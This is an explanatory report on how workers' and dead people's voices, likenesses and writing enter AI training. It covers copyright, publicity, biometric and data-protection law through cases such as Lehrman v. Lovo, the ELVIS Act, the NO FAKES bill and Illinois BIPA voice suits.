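# Consent and rights over workers' and dead people's voices, likenesses and writing in AI training

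## How a voice, a face or a piece of writing ends up in an AI model

AI models that speak, produce pictures of people or write text learn from examples that people made. Developers collect many of these examples from the public internet and pay for studio recordings. Employers hold more examples in recorded calls, training videos, emails and support chats. The speakers and writers may have rights over this material, and so may their employers and, after a death, their heirs. Several laws and contracts can apply at once, and no single law decides between these parties. Which law or contract matters depends on what someone did with the recording or text.

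Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, its parameters, by running the model on data. It is one step in a longer chain.

### From the microphone to the model

Suppose a narrator records safety instructions for an employer's training video. The employer stores the audio on a server with the script and the narrator's name, and so far has used it only for the video.

A recording enters AI training when someone copies the file into a dataset. A speech model needs short audio clips with transcripts. Microsoft, for instance, asks business customers who want a high-quality custom voice to supply transcribed recordings of single sentences or turns of dialogue, each under 15 seconds long. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes the usual pipeline for larger datasets, in which programs download videos, podcasts and audiobooks, find the speech,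 tell the speakers apart, transcribe the words and discard noisy clips. To train a Turkish speech system, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (*Alania-2*, 2026) began with 38,494 YouTube recordings, 9,216 hours in all, and kept 1,772 hours. Their software sorted the speech into 19,969 groups by the sound of the speaker's voice. The videos had Creative Commons licences, which are public copyright permissions, but such a licence normally comes from the uploader, who may not be the person speaking.

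Speakers' names tend to get lost between recording and training. King points out that nobody has properly analysed which speakers the common datasets contain, and that it is hard even to tell whether the same speaker appears in several parts of a large collection. A narrator who asks whether a public speech model was trained on a particular recording may find that the developer does not know.

Next, software turns the sound into numbers. One common form is the spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Newer systems mostly use audio tokens, which are codes from a fixed list, each standing for a feature of a short slice of sound. Qwen (2026), the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba, built a version that uses 12.5 slices a second and 16 codes a slice, or 200 codes a second. Many systems also compute a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that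 summarises how one voice differs from others. This closely resembles a voiceprint, a set of voice measurements that can identify the speaker, and the resemblance matters under biometric law.

In training, the model receives a sentence of text and the audio codes up to some point, and predicts the next code. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the correct code slightly more likely. Qwen's training repeated steps like this over more than five million hours of speech. The narrator's recording leaves small changes across the finished model's parameters, mixed with the effects of everyone else's recordings, rather than a file that someone could open. To produce speech, the model converts typed text to codes and the codes to sound. It picks at random among likely ways of saying a sentence, so the same text comes out a little differently each time.

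A voice can also reach a model indirectly, through another model's output. A larger model generated ninety per cent of the speech used to train Alania-2. A promise not to train on someone's recordings does not obviously cover training on the output of a model trained on them.

### Training, cloning and publishing

A developer may train a general speech model on thousands of voices. Someone else may use that model to build a voice clone, a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular person. A third party may publish audio made with the clone. In the narrator's case, the three parties could be a software company, the employer and an advertising agency, acting years apart.

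The law treats training a model on voice recordings, cloning a voice and publishing the clone differently. Training involves copying recordings, so copyright infringement is the obvious claim against it. Cloning singles out one person, which raises the question of whether that person consented and, where software measures the voice, whether biometric law applies. Publishing presents the clone to an audience, often to sell something, and the right of publicity mainly applies at this stage. In Lehrman v. Lovo, two voice actors sued a voice-generation company over the training, the distribution of clones and the advertising as separate wrongs, according to the law blog HHR Art Law.

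### How much audio a clone needs

ElevenLabs' guide *Voice cloning* describes the two main ways to clone a voice, both of which the company sells. An instant clone uses a short sample as a reference while the model generates speech, without changing the model's parameters. A professional clone does change them, through further training on one person's recordings, called fine-tuning. The instant clone is ready at once but is less reliable when the text calls for a manner of speaking that the sample lacks, so a clone made from calm narration may sound wrong when reading angry lines.

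A few seconds of speech can be enough to clone a person's voice because the general model has already learned how voices vary from a great deal of other people's speech. According to King, the sample mainly steers the model towards a speaker it could more or less produce anyway, and it carries over some traits better than others. One well-known research system, for example, could not reproduce Scottish accents.

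Modern voice-cloning systems need a sample of 3 to 10 seconds, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR (2026)*. Qwen advertises cloning from three seconds of audio. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3: Instant Custom Voice* takes up to ten seconds, plus a recorded statement of consent. Companies that offer both kinds of clone ask for the following amounts of audio.

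| Provider | Clone from a short sample | Clone from further training |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 10 seconds minimum, 1–2 minutes recommended | 30–180 minutes |
| Microsoft | 1 minute | 300–2,000 utterances, about 30 minutes to 3 hours |
| Saygili and colleagues | 3–30 seconds, 20–30 recommended | 1–5 minutes |

The low figure in the last row comes from Saygili and colleagues, who fine-tune a small add-on to the model instead of the whole model. The training takes about two minutes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the speaker, instant clones scored about 0.65 and fine-tuned ones about 0.77. The comparison covers only four speakers, but it suggests that a close copy no longer requires hours in a studio.

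Almost any recorded work call is therefore long enough to clone a worker's voice. Recording several people together gives little protection, because software can isolate one speaker from a meeting, according to ElevenLabs, though it works poorly when people talk over each other. Providers do check for consent. Before fine-tuning a clone, Saygili and colleagues require the speaker to read a random sentence aloud, and they compare that reading with the uploaded audio. For instant clones, they rely on the user's word that the speaker agreed.

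### Whether listeners can tell

A voice clone can sound human without sounding like the person it copies, so researchers test the two separately. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested both, using clones of 220 American speakers made with ElevenLabs' instant service and 604 listeners recruited online. One group of 304 heard no mention of AI and judged whether pairs of clips came from the same person. Listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time when a real clip was paired with a clone of that speaker. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the median listener gave that answer 11% of the time. The other 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would score 50%.

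*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller gap between clones and real voices. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 clones, each built from about four minutes of speech. They judged the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second group heard the same real voices alongside AI voices with no human original, and judged the AI voices human 41% of the time and the real voices 81%. Copying an actual speaker seems to have produced more realistic voices than designing them from scratch. The researchers removed glitches and breaths from all the clips, which probably helped the clones. They ran the tests in October 2024, so the figures describe an older generation of tools.

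*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the larger and more recent test, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game. Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes overall but only 61.3% of those from commercial systems. They accepted 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7% in a 2021 version of the game. The players were self-selected and skewed young, so these results shouldn't be taken as population figures. Still, the drop could make it harder for people to convince a court or an employer that a recording is authentic.

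The evidence is less settled on whether listeners hear a clone as the same person as its source. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of clips from 100 public figures to 1,290 listeners. In 41% of responses, listeners judged a clone and a real recording of its source to be different people. But they said the same of two real recordings of one speaker 31% of the time, so the result does not flatly contradict Barrington and colleagues. Tang and Groh took their clips from assorted interviews and podcasts, while the speakers in the earlier study all answered prompts through the same web application. This difference in recording conditions probably explains much of the gap between the results. Recognition matters legally because a claim over someone's likeness can fail if people do not recognise the person. New York's highest court rejected the actress Lindsay Lohan's claim over a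 video-game character for that reason in 2018.

### Faces and writing

Faces enter AI models in much the same way. Developers gather captioned photographs and video, and many image models learn to turn random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits a description. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated head shots from photographs. Lavan and colleagues cite others in which people judged AI faces to be human more often than they did real faces. A single model can now also generate voices and faces together. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models (2026)* describes a small addition to a model that generates video with sound, which makes the characters speak in a voice taken from a short recording.

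Film and television contracts use two terms for the results. A digital replica is a computer-made version of an identifiable person's voice or likeness in a performance the person did not give. A synthetic performer is an AI-made character that appears human but is not recognisable as any real performer. The distinction can depend on a single typed instruction. In *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica (2024)*, SAG-AFTRA, the US union of screen actors, voice actors and broadcasters, told members that a producer needs a performer's consent to type in their name and a feature, such as their eyes, to create a character with that recognisable feature.

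Text raises a different issue for most office workers, because a model can learn from their writing without copying their identity. A language model learns by predicting the next word across large amounts of writing, and a company can then fine-tune it on a smaller set of its own documents. If that set holds ten years of a support agent's replies, the model may pick up how the agent handles a disputed refund, including the agent's turns of phrase. Customers who read the model's answers would not think of the agent, but the company has captured the agent's knowledge and perhaps style, which may be the most valuable thing the agent had. Laws about likeness offer little protection in such a case. The exception is when the model repeats names or whole passages from its training text, or when someone instructs it to write as a named person.

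### Whose work, and whose model

An employee works under an employer's direction, and under US copyright law the employer is normally the legal author of what the employee creates as part of the job, known as a "work made for hire". A freelancer is self-employed, usually with several clients, and keeps the copyright unless a contract or a special rule for certain commissioned works provides otherwise. "Contractor" is a broader term for anyone who works for a client without being its employee, including people who work in the client's office every day, sometimes through an agency, and whose calls and emails look just like an employee's. Courts look at the actual working relationship, not the job title, to decide whether someone is an employee. US federal labour law protects employees who organise in a union, but not independent contractors.

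An internal model, such as an assistant that drafts replies for the support team, serves only the organisation that trained it. A commercial model is one that the organisation sells or offers to outsiders. A worker might accept internal use but object strongly to commercial use. A company can turn an internal model into a commercial one without making any new recordings, so it matters whether the original permission distinguished between the two.

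### Five bodies of law

Copyright gives the author of an original work, such as an article, a script or a sound recording, control over copying and distributing it. It protects the particular recording or wording but not the facts, the ideas or the sound of the voice. The US Copyright Office has therefore concluded that a replica of someone's voice alone does not infringe copyright.

The right of publicity lets people control commercial use of their name, their likeness and often their voice. In the United States it comes mostly from state law, so states differ on what it covers and whether it continues after death.

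Biometric privacy law covers bodily measurements that can identify someone, such as fingerprints, voiceprints or the geometry of a face. The best-known statute, in Illinois, requires private companies to get written permission before they collect these measurements.

Data protection law applies to any information about an identifiable person, including work emails. Organisations must have a lawful reason for using the information, and people have the right to see it and sometimes to have it erased. The main example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and the United States has no general federal equivalent.

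A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers. It sets terms for everyone in the jobs it covers, and an individual worker's contract usually cannot set worse ones.

These laws overlap, so taking the questions in a sensible order saves work. The first is who holds which right, because permission from someone who does not hold the right has no effect. A narrator's employer, for example, may own the recording and still have no say over the voice. The next is what the person agreed to and whether they could realistically have refused. If a union agreement covers the work, it may add conditions or payments that a signature does not waive. If the person has died, someone else must have the authority to agree, and in some places nobody does. Finally, someone has to show that the voice or text went into the model and then get the use stopped, which may mean taking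 down an advertisement or, much harder, removing a voice from a trained model.

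## Who owns the recording and who controls the voice

The employer usually owns the copyright in the narrator's safety recording, while the narrator normally keeps control over commercial use of the voice. An AI company that buys the file from the employer gets the right to copy the recorded sounds, but it may have no right to make the narrator's voice read out a new sentence.

### How an employer comes to own a recording

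Courts decide whether a recording is a work made for hire by asking whether it is the kind of work the employee normally does, whether the employee made it mostly during working hours, and whether it served the employer at least in part. A staff narrator's recordings easily meet this test, but an accountant who records the office phone greeting as a favour could argue that the greeting does not.

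The rule for freelancers is stricter. Their work counts as made for hire only if both sides sign a document saying so and the work fits one of nine categories in the statute. One category is parts of audiovisual works, so narration for a training video can qualify. Congress added sound recordings as a category in 1999 but removed them a year later, after musicians protested. A freelancer who records a stand-alone audio course therefore normally owns the copyright until signing it over. Many companies add a clause that transfers the copyright in case the work doesn't qualify as made for hire.

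Under copyright law, the owner of a recording can copy, edit and sell it, and train a model on it. A person's right over their voice rarely interferes with use of the recording itself. In 2020, the federal appeals court in New York rejected a publicity claim by the rapper 50 Cent against Rick Ross, who had used part of "In Da Club" on a free mixtape. The court treated the dispute as one about copying a recording, which copyright law alone governs. New York's publicity statute also lets a recording's copyright owner license or sell the recording if the person recorded gave the owner that right in writing. An AI company could read this as covering a sale for training. The statute is much harder to apply to new sentences generated by a voice clone, because those are not in the recording.

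### Singers and their imitators

Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act limits the copyright in a sound recording to the actual sounds, so anyone may record an imitation, however close. This lets musicians make soundalike covers, but singers had to rely on other laws when advertisers hired impersonators.

Midler v. Ford concerned an imitation of Bette Midler's voice in a car commercial. Ford's advertising agency had asked Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance", but her agent refused. The agency had permission to use the song, so it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that this broke California's judge-made law, even though nobody had copied a recording. The law barred sellers from deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury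 awarded Midler $400,000.

Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials, won a similar case against Frito-Lay in 1992 over a radio advertisement for Doritos. The jury awarded $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the misuse of his voice. On appeal, Frito-Lay argued that copyright law displaced the claim, since Congress had allowed soundalikes. The court disagreed because Waits was suing over his voice, which copyright does not cover.

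Most American voice claims derive from these two cases, but the cases help few workers, because support agents and most narrators do not have widely known voices. California also has a publicity statute with no fame requirement, but the Midler court read it as covering a person's actual voice, not an imitation. A clone computed from someone's real recordings is not clearly either one. The issue is being litigated in California, where a judge has let former NPR host David Greene's claims over a Google AI voice go ahead, according to Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*.

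### What Lovo told two voice actors

The most detailed American ruling on cloned voices concerns two working actors who were not widely known. In Lehrman v. Lovo, J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in Manhattan, decided which of their claims could proceed (*Opinion and Order*, 2025). Lovo had asked him to dismiss the case before either side presented evidence, so he had to assume that the actors' account was true.

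On that account, both actors found the work through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" offered Linnea Sage a job recording test scripts for radio advertisements. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, the user replied that they would stay inside the company and so "will not require rights of any sort". The user repeated this when Sage asked about broadcasting. Sage received $400. In May 2020 another anonymous user hired Paul Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for and got a guarantee that the client would use the scripts for nothing else, and received $1,200. Both users worked for Lovo, a company that sells AI voice-overs by subscription. The actors say that "tomlsg" was one of its founders.

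In July 2023 the actors listened to a podcast about the Hollywood strikes and heard a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo offered that voice to its subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman". When the actors' lawyers wrote to Lovo, the company acknowledged that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings but called its use "fully permissioned". It said the two voices sold poorly and that it had removed them. The actors dispute that it removed them.

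The actors sued in May 2024 and later added copyright claims. Oetken sorted the claims as follows.

| Claim | Result, July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Went ahead | The Fiverr messages limited what Lovo could do |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Went ahead | A recognisable clone can count as use of a voice |
| New York consumer protection law | Went ahead | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights it lacked |
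| Copyright: playing Sage's real recording to investors and online | Went ahead | Lovo had no licence to promote itself with the recording |
| Copyright: training | Fell, with leave to amend | The actors had not explained how training works |
| Copyright: the clones' output | Fell | Section 114(b) permits imitation |
| Copyright: helping customers infringe | Fell | The customers had copied no recording |
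| Federal trademark law | Fell | The voices were the product, not a brand |
| Fraud | Fell | It repeated the contract claim and showed no suitable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Fell | The Civil Rights Law displaces such claims |

### Why the contract and voice claims went ahead

The contract claim rested on the chat messages. Lovo argued that New York requires some long-running agreements to be in writing and signed. Oetken answered that chat messages count as writing and that a screen name can be a signature. Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami, in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, consider this a broad view of how people make contracts today. The ruling matters to any freelancer who settles terms by message without a formal document.

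Fiverr's standard terms would have helped the actors much less. They generally give the buyer the copyright, but for voice-overs they grant only "basic rights", which exclude commercials, and Lovo admitted that it had not paid for more. Basic rights still allow any other purpose, which would arguably include training a model. Oetken found it plausible that the messages had overridden that permission, since making test scripts or doing academic research does not involve building a commercial voice generator. If Lehrman and Sage had not asked what the recordings were for, Lovo would have had a much better argument that it had a licence to train.

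The voice claim came under sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law. A plaintiff must show that someone used their name, portrait, picture or voice in New York for advertising or trade without written consent. The plaintiff need not be famous, which makes the law far more useful to ordinary workers than Midler's case.

Lovo argued that because New York had passed a separate provision in 2021 on digital replicas of dead people, the older law must not cover replicas of the living. Oetken rejected this because the state's highest court had already accepted, in Lindsay Lohan's case, that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait", so legislators had no need to add living people. He also held that Lovo could not avoid the claim by giving the voices invented names.

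New York gives plaintiffs one year from first publication to sue, and Lovo had begun promoting the voices long before May 2023. But republication restarts that period, and the clones kept producing new clips. Oetken thought the new clips might make the suit timely, and left the question open until both sides had produced evidence.

In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (right of publicity), the law professor Rebecca Tushnet doubts that the voice claim reaches as far as the ruling suggests. She reads the New York cases as applying the statute to advertising a product with someone's voice, but not to selling a product that contains the voice. Lovo would then be liable for its demonstrations and promotional videos, but perhaps not for the subscription service, where most of the harm probably occurred. Oetken did not directly settle this. He relied mostly on the promotional material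 and added that Lehrman's clone was allegedly Lovo's default voice.

The same disagreement affects Lovo's customers. Oetken wrote that subscribers could be liable under New York law. The consumer claim survived because they had paid for a voice free of legal restrictions and received one that could expose them to liability. Tushnet would limit their liability to their own advertising and trade uses. On either view, an employer that uses a rented voice in a New York advertisement cannot safely rely on the seller's assurance that it comes with all rights.

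In rejecting the trademark claim, Oetken imagined a newcomer to the profession who happens to sound like Sage. If Sage's voice were a trademark, Sage could sue the newcomer for working. The same problem limits what new voice laws can sensibly do. Trademark law can protect a famous performer against a false suggestion of endorsement, and Waits had also won on that ground. But Lehrman and Sage sell narration, and customers buy the voice as the service itself.

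### The clones' output and copyright

Copyright gave the actors no claim over the clones' speech. Lovo's software, Genny, produced new recordings with the actors' pitch, timbre and cadence rather than replaying the ones they had sold. Oetken treated these as imitations under section 114(b), as if a human mimic had made them. He left room for a rare exception in which a clone generates a perfect copy of an existing recording.

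A human mimic only listens to a recording, whereas a cloning company first copies it into its system. That earlier copying doesn't make a new sentence a copy of an old one. So the actors' remaining copyright claim, apart from the one over Sage's actual recording, depended on what happened during training.

### The copyright claim over training

Oetken dismissed the training claim because the actors alleged little more than that Lovo had used the recordings "to train Genny". They never explained what training is, so he could not tell which of a copyright owner's rights Lovo might have infringed. He suggested that fixing this could be "straightforward", even without access to Lovo's code, because the actors could use public information about how such systems work.

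The plaintiffs' second amended complaint, filed on 31 July 2025, alleged that Lovo had converted their recordings into spectrograms, or grids of sound energy. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo called this guesswork taken from two blog posts about other models. It also argued that a spectrogram is a chart, that making a chart of a sound does not copy it, and that any pieces of the recordings it might have processed were too slight to count.

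The chart argument is weaker than it looks, because the statute covers copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds", and software can turn a detailed spectrogram back into audio close to the original. A developer also normally has to copy the audio file before computing anything from it. But Lovo may have been right that the actors didn't allege that copying clearly enough.

Lovo's other defence was fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the work. Lovo argued that training serves a new purpose and does not replace the recordings, that the scripts were functional, and that the public never receives a copy. It also said there was no market for the recordings, since the actors had made them for Lovo from Lovo's scripts.

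Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* notes that two California judges sided with AI developers in June 2025, finding for different reasons that training on copyrighted works was fair use. The judge in the Anthropic case called training on books "exceedingly transformative". The judge in the Meta case ruled for the company mainly because the authors suing Meta had too little evidence of market harm, and warned that a fair use defence could fail in other cases if AI output flooded the market.

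That warning gives the performers their best chance to argue their case. *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc. Entry 55* (2025), the actors' reply to Lovo, has a section on Lovo's effect on the market for their voice recordings. Lovo advertised its clones as a cheaper substitute for hiring an actor, whereas a language model trained on a novel isn't usually meant to stand in for its author. Levi and colleagues likewise distinguish voice cloning from cases about text and images in which nobody was trying to replicate the original.

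Fair use depends partly on harm to the market for the copyrighted work, in this case old test scripts. A voice clone takes future work from the actor, but it is not obvious that this harms the market for those scripts. The performers can answer that there is now a market for training recordings. Lovo paid $1,600 for some, although it had said they were for another purpose.

Oetken never ruled on the revised claim. He had scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026, but Lovo informed the court in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) that it had filed for liquidation on 27 May. The judge paused the whole case the next day, as US bankruptcy law requires. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its debts at $17,788. Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports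 that the bankruptcy court nevertheless listed it as a "no-asset" case, which means that creditors should expect little or nothing. The July 2025 opinion is still useful to other performers, but Lehrman and Sage may never receive any money from Lovo.

### Whether training alone can breach the right of publicity

The right of publicity probably does not apply if a developer trains a general speech model on the narrator's recordings along with thousands of others, and nothing the model produces sounds like the narrator. A claim usually depends on people recognising the person, and here they would have nothing to recognise. In Lovo's case, the actors had colleagues who recognised them, as well as the company's own boasts about accuracy.

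Performers can reply that New York's law refers to using a voice "for the purposes of trade", and a company that trains a commercial product on someone's voice has, in an ordinary sense, used it for trade. Copyright law is an obstacle to this argument. Oetken held that the federal Copyright Act does not displace sections 50 and 51, because they protect a person's identity and copyright does not. If no identity appears in the output, the complaint starts to look like one about copying recordings, which only the copyright owner can bring.

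Jason Isbell and several other musicians have sued the music generator Suno in Massachusetts. They claim that Suno extracts and exploits attributes that identify them, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over the use of their voices to develop AI. Both companies asked federal judges in the summer of 2026 to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

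Employees are in a worse position than Lehrman and Sage, who at least had registered copyrights in their own recordings. An employer owns the copyright in a staff narrator's work, so the narrator can't use copyright to stop the employer from training a model on it. The narrator has a publicity claim only if the model produces a recognisable voice. Neither right covers much of the training, which is restricted only if a contract, a union agreement or a law on personal data applies. The main American law that might cover it is Illinois's voiceprint law, because it regulates taking measurements of a voice as well as publishing the result.

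### Beijing and Berlin

A Chinese case comes closest to an employer passing on its workers' recordings. A dubbing artist named Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The company gave audio to a software firm and let it use and modify the data commercially. The firm built a text-to-speech voice from one of Yin's recordings and sold it through intermediaries, and it ended up in an app.

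The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Yin in April 2024. China's Civil Code protects a person's voice as it does their portrait, and the court applied this to an AI voice that listeners can connect to a particular person by its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. It held that copyright in the recordings did not include permission to process the voice with AI. The media company and the software firm had to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The software firm and the app's operator had to apologise, but the operator and the intermediaries paid no damages because the court found that they were not at fault.

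For employers, the order against the media company is striking because the company had only handed over files it owned. An American court would probably find it harder to make such an order, because the company did not clone the voice or publish the clone, and New York's statute lets copyright owners deal in recordings if they have that right in writing. The worker might have to rely on a contract, as Lehrman and Sage did.

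Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, sued a YouTuber who had used an AI voice similar to his in two satirical political videos that also promoted an online shop. The YouTuber said he had obtained the voice lawfully from a software provider. In August 2025 a regional court in Berlin held that German law's general right of personality covers the voice, and that many listeners would think the AI voice was Lehmann's. It did not accept satire as a defence, because the videos were not about Lehmann and the voice mainly served to attract viewers. The court awarded €4,000, the fee it thought Lehmann could have charged.

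Both courts, like Oetken, relied on whether listeners could recognise a voice. Neither ruling establishes that training is unlawful when the output resembles nobody.

### Tennessee's rule on cloning tools

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, closes some gaps in earlier law by defining "voice" to include a simulation. The Act therefore covers a close imitation even if nobody replays a recording, and it protects people who are not famous. Anyone who publishes a person's voice knowing they lack permission is liable.

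The Act also makes a company liable for distributing software or another service whose primary purpose or function is to produce an individual's voice or likeness without authorisation. This gives a performer someone to sue besides anonymous users, but much depends on the word "primary". A website that offers only clones of country singers who never agreed would easily meet that test. The maker of a general cloning service would reply that most customers clone themselves or people who have consented. Its safeguards and advertising would be important evidence, and Lovo's marketing would not have helped its defence. Because the rule depends on what a tool is for, it does not cover the training of an ordinary speech model.

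Record companies can sue under the Act on behalf of artists signed exclusively to them, but most employees have no one with a similar financial interest in defending them.

### The NO FAKES Act

A federal bill, S. 4591, would give everyone, famous or not, a single national right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in May 2026 with members of both parties, and then proposed replacement wording in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). The right would cover only replicas that are new, computer-generated, highly realistic and "readily identifiable" as the person. It would not cover remixing or remastering a recording with the copyright owner's permission, so employers and record companies would keep their usual control over the recordings they own.

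People could license the right but not sell it while alive, and creditors could not seize it in a bankruptcy. A licence from a living adult could last at most ten years. The licence would need a signature and a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, so a line in an employment contract about "all media now known" would probably not be enough. Some states already void certain vague replica clauses. For people under 18, the limit would be five years, the licence would end at 18, and a court would have to approve it. None of these limits would apply where a collective agreement deals with digital replicas. A film or recording that lawfully contains a replica could stay in use after the licence ends, within the licence's terms.

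After death, the right would pass to heirs or others for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the preceding two years and filing a notice with the Copyright Office. Keeping an identifiable old recording on sale would count as use. A singer's estate could easily meet these conditions, but a call-centre worker's family usually could not and would lose the right after ten years. State laws set different terms.

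The bill targets people who make an unauthorised replica available to the public, and those who distribute tools made or marketed mainly for replicating specifically identified people. Except for online platforms, which have a separate notice system, they would be liable only if they knew the replica or tool was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. The bill does not cover training a model. It also seems not to cover replicas used only inside a company, which may be the most likely use for many workers, so an employer could clone the narrator's voice for staff-only videos without breaching it.

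As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would require platforms to take down an unauthorised replica as soon as feasible after a valid notice, and to tell the person who posted it. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the file's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular piece of material.

The exceptions cover news, public affairs and sports broadcasts. They also cover documentaries and biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless these give the false impression that the person really took part. The May version also exempts commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. Libraries and non-profit educational institutions have their own exemptions, with conditions.

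Civil-liberties groups think these exceptions will not work well in practice. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Platforms' incentives support that concern, because leaving up an unlawful replica risks a lawsuit, while removing a lawful parody risks annoying a user. Large sites will be tempted to skip the judgement needed to decide whether a video is satire or creates a false impression.

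The sponsors reply that the bill excludes uses that the First Amendment protects. The Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* adds that the revised bill gives users a counter-notice procedure for contesting removals. This is an improvement, but it helps only after the material has come down. If someone posts a satirical clip two days before an election and successfully contests its removal, the clip may still not be restored until after the vote.

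The same statement from Blackburn's office says the bill would override future state laws on digital replicas. Existing laws such as Tennessee's would presumably survive, but states that have not yet passed one could lose the chance to set stricter rules, for instance on replicas used at work.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight. It is the fourth version in about three years, and Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) suggests that the bill's wider support in media and technology may give it the best chance so far. In early December 2026 the full Senate had not yet voted on it. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

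## When the law treats a voice as biometric or personal data

A narrator can bring a privacy claim over AI training without being famous, owning the recording or pointing to a clone that listeners recognise. Illinois has the strictest American privacy statute that covers voices.

### What the Illinois Act requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) protects "biometric identifiers", which include fingerprints, scans of face geometry and voiceprints. It excludes photographs and writing samples, so it does not help an employee whose emails were used to train a language model. The Act does not define "voiceprint", and much of the current litigation is about what the word means.

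Before a private company collects, buys or otherwise obtains a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and get a written release, which can be an electronic signature. It must publish a policy for destroying voiceprints once the original purpose is met or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. It needs consent to share a voiceprint, with a few exceptions such as a warrant. It may not sell or otherwise profit from a voiceprint, even with the person's consent.

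The Act lets employers make signing a release a condition of the job, but they must first give notice of a specific purpose. A release that a call-centre agent signed so that software could check who was logging in would not obviously cover training a voice model. Some workers have no claim against their employer, because the Act exempts government bodies, contractors working for them and most financial institutions.

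### What a violation costs

The Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that people can sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without showing actual harm. A company that was negligent owes $1,000 per violation, and one that acted intentionally or recklessly owes $5,000, or the person's actual loss if that is greater. A court can also order the company to pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees and to stop the violation.

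In a 2023 case about fingerprint scans at the White Castle restaurant chain, the same court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that this could cost it $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to at most one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them by the same method. A federal appeals court applied the change to cases already pending, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

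Suppose a developer takes voiceprints from 10,000 Illinois speakers without asking, using 20 recordings of each.

| Rule | Negligent | Intentional or reckless |
|---|---|---|
| One recovery per person (now) | $10 million | $50 million |
| One recovery per collection (before the change) | $200 million | $1 billion |

The total could still be higher than the figure in the first row, because the 2024 change limits recovery for collection and for disclosure separately. If the developer also gave the voiceprints to a business partner, the speakers could try to recover twice. The total could also be lower. Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) notes that the appeals court's reasoning supports companies' argument that judges may award less than the full amount. Settlements also reduce the total. In 2023, Whole Foods paid $300,000 to 330 warehouse workers whose voiceprints it had allegedly used to verify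 their identities, or about $900 each before legal fees.

### The May 2026 suits over voice models

Seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine proposed class actions in Chicago's federal court in one week of May 2026. The defendants are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google and its parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung (Meisel, 2026, *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*). The plaintiffs include Chicago broadcaster Carol Marin and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. Musicians had already brought similar claims against Google and two AI music companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026).

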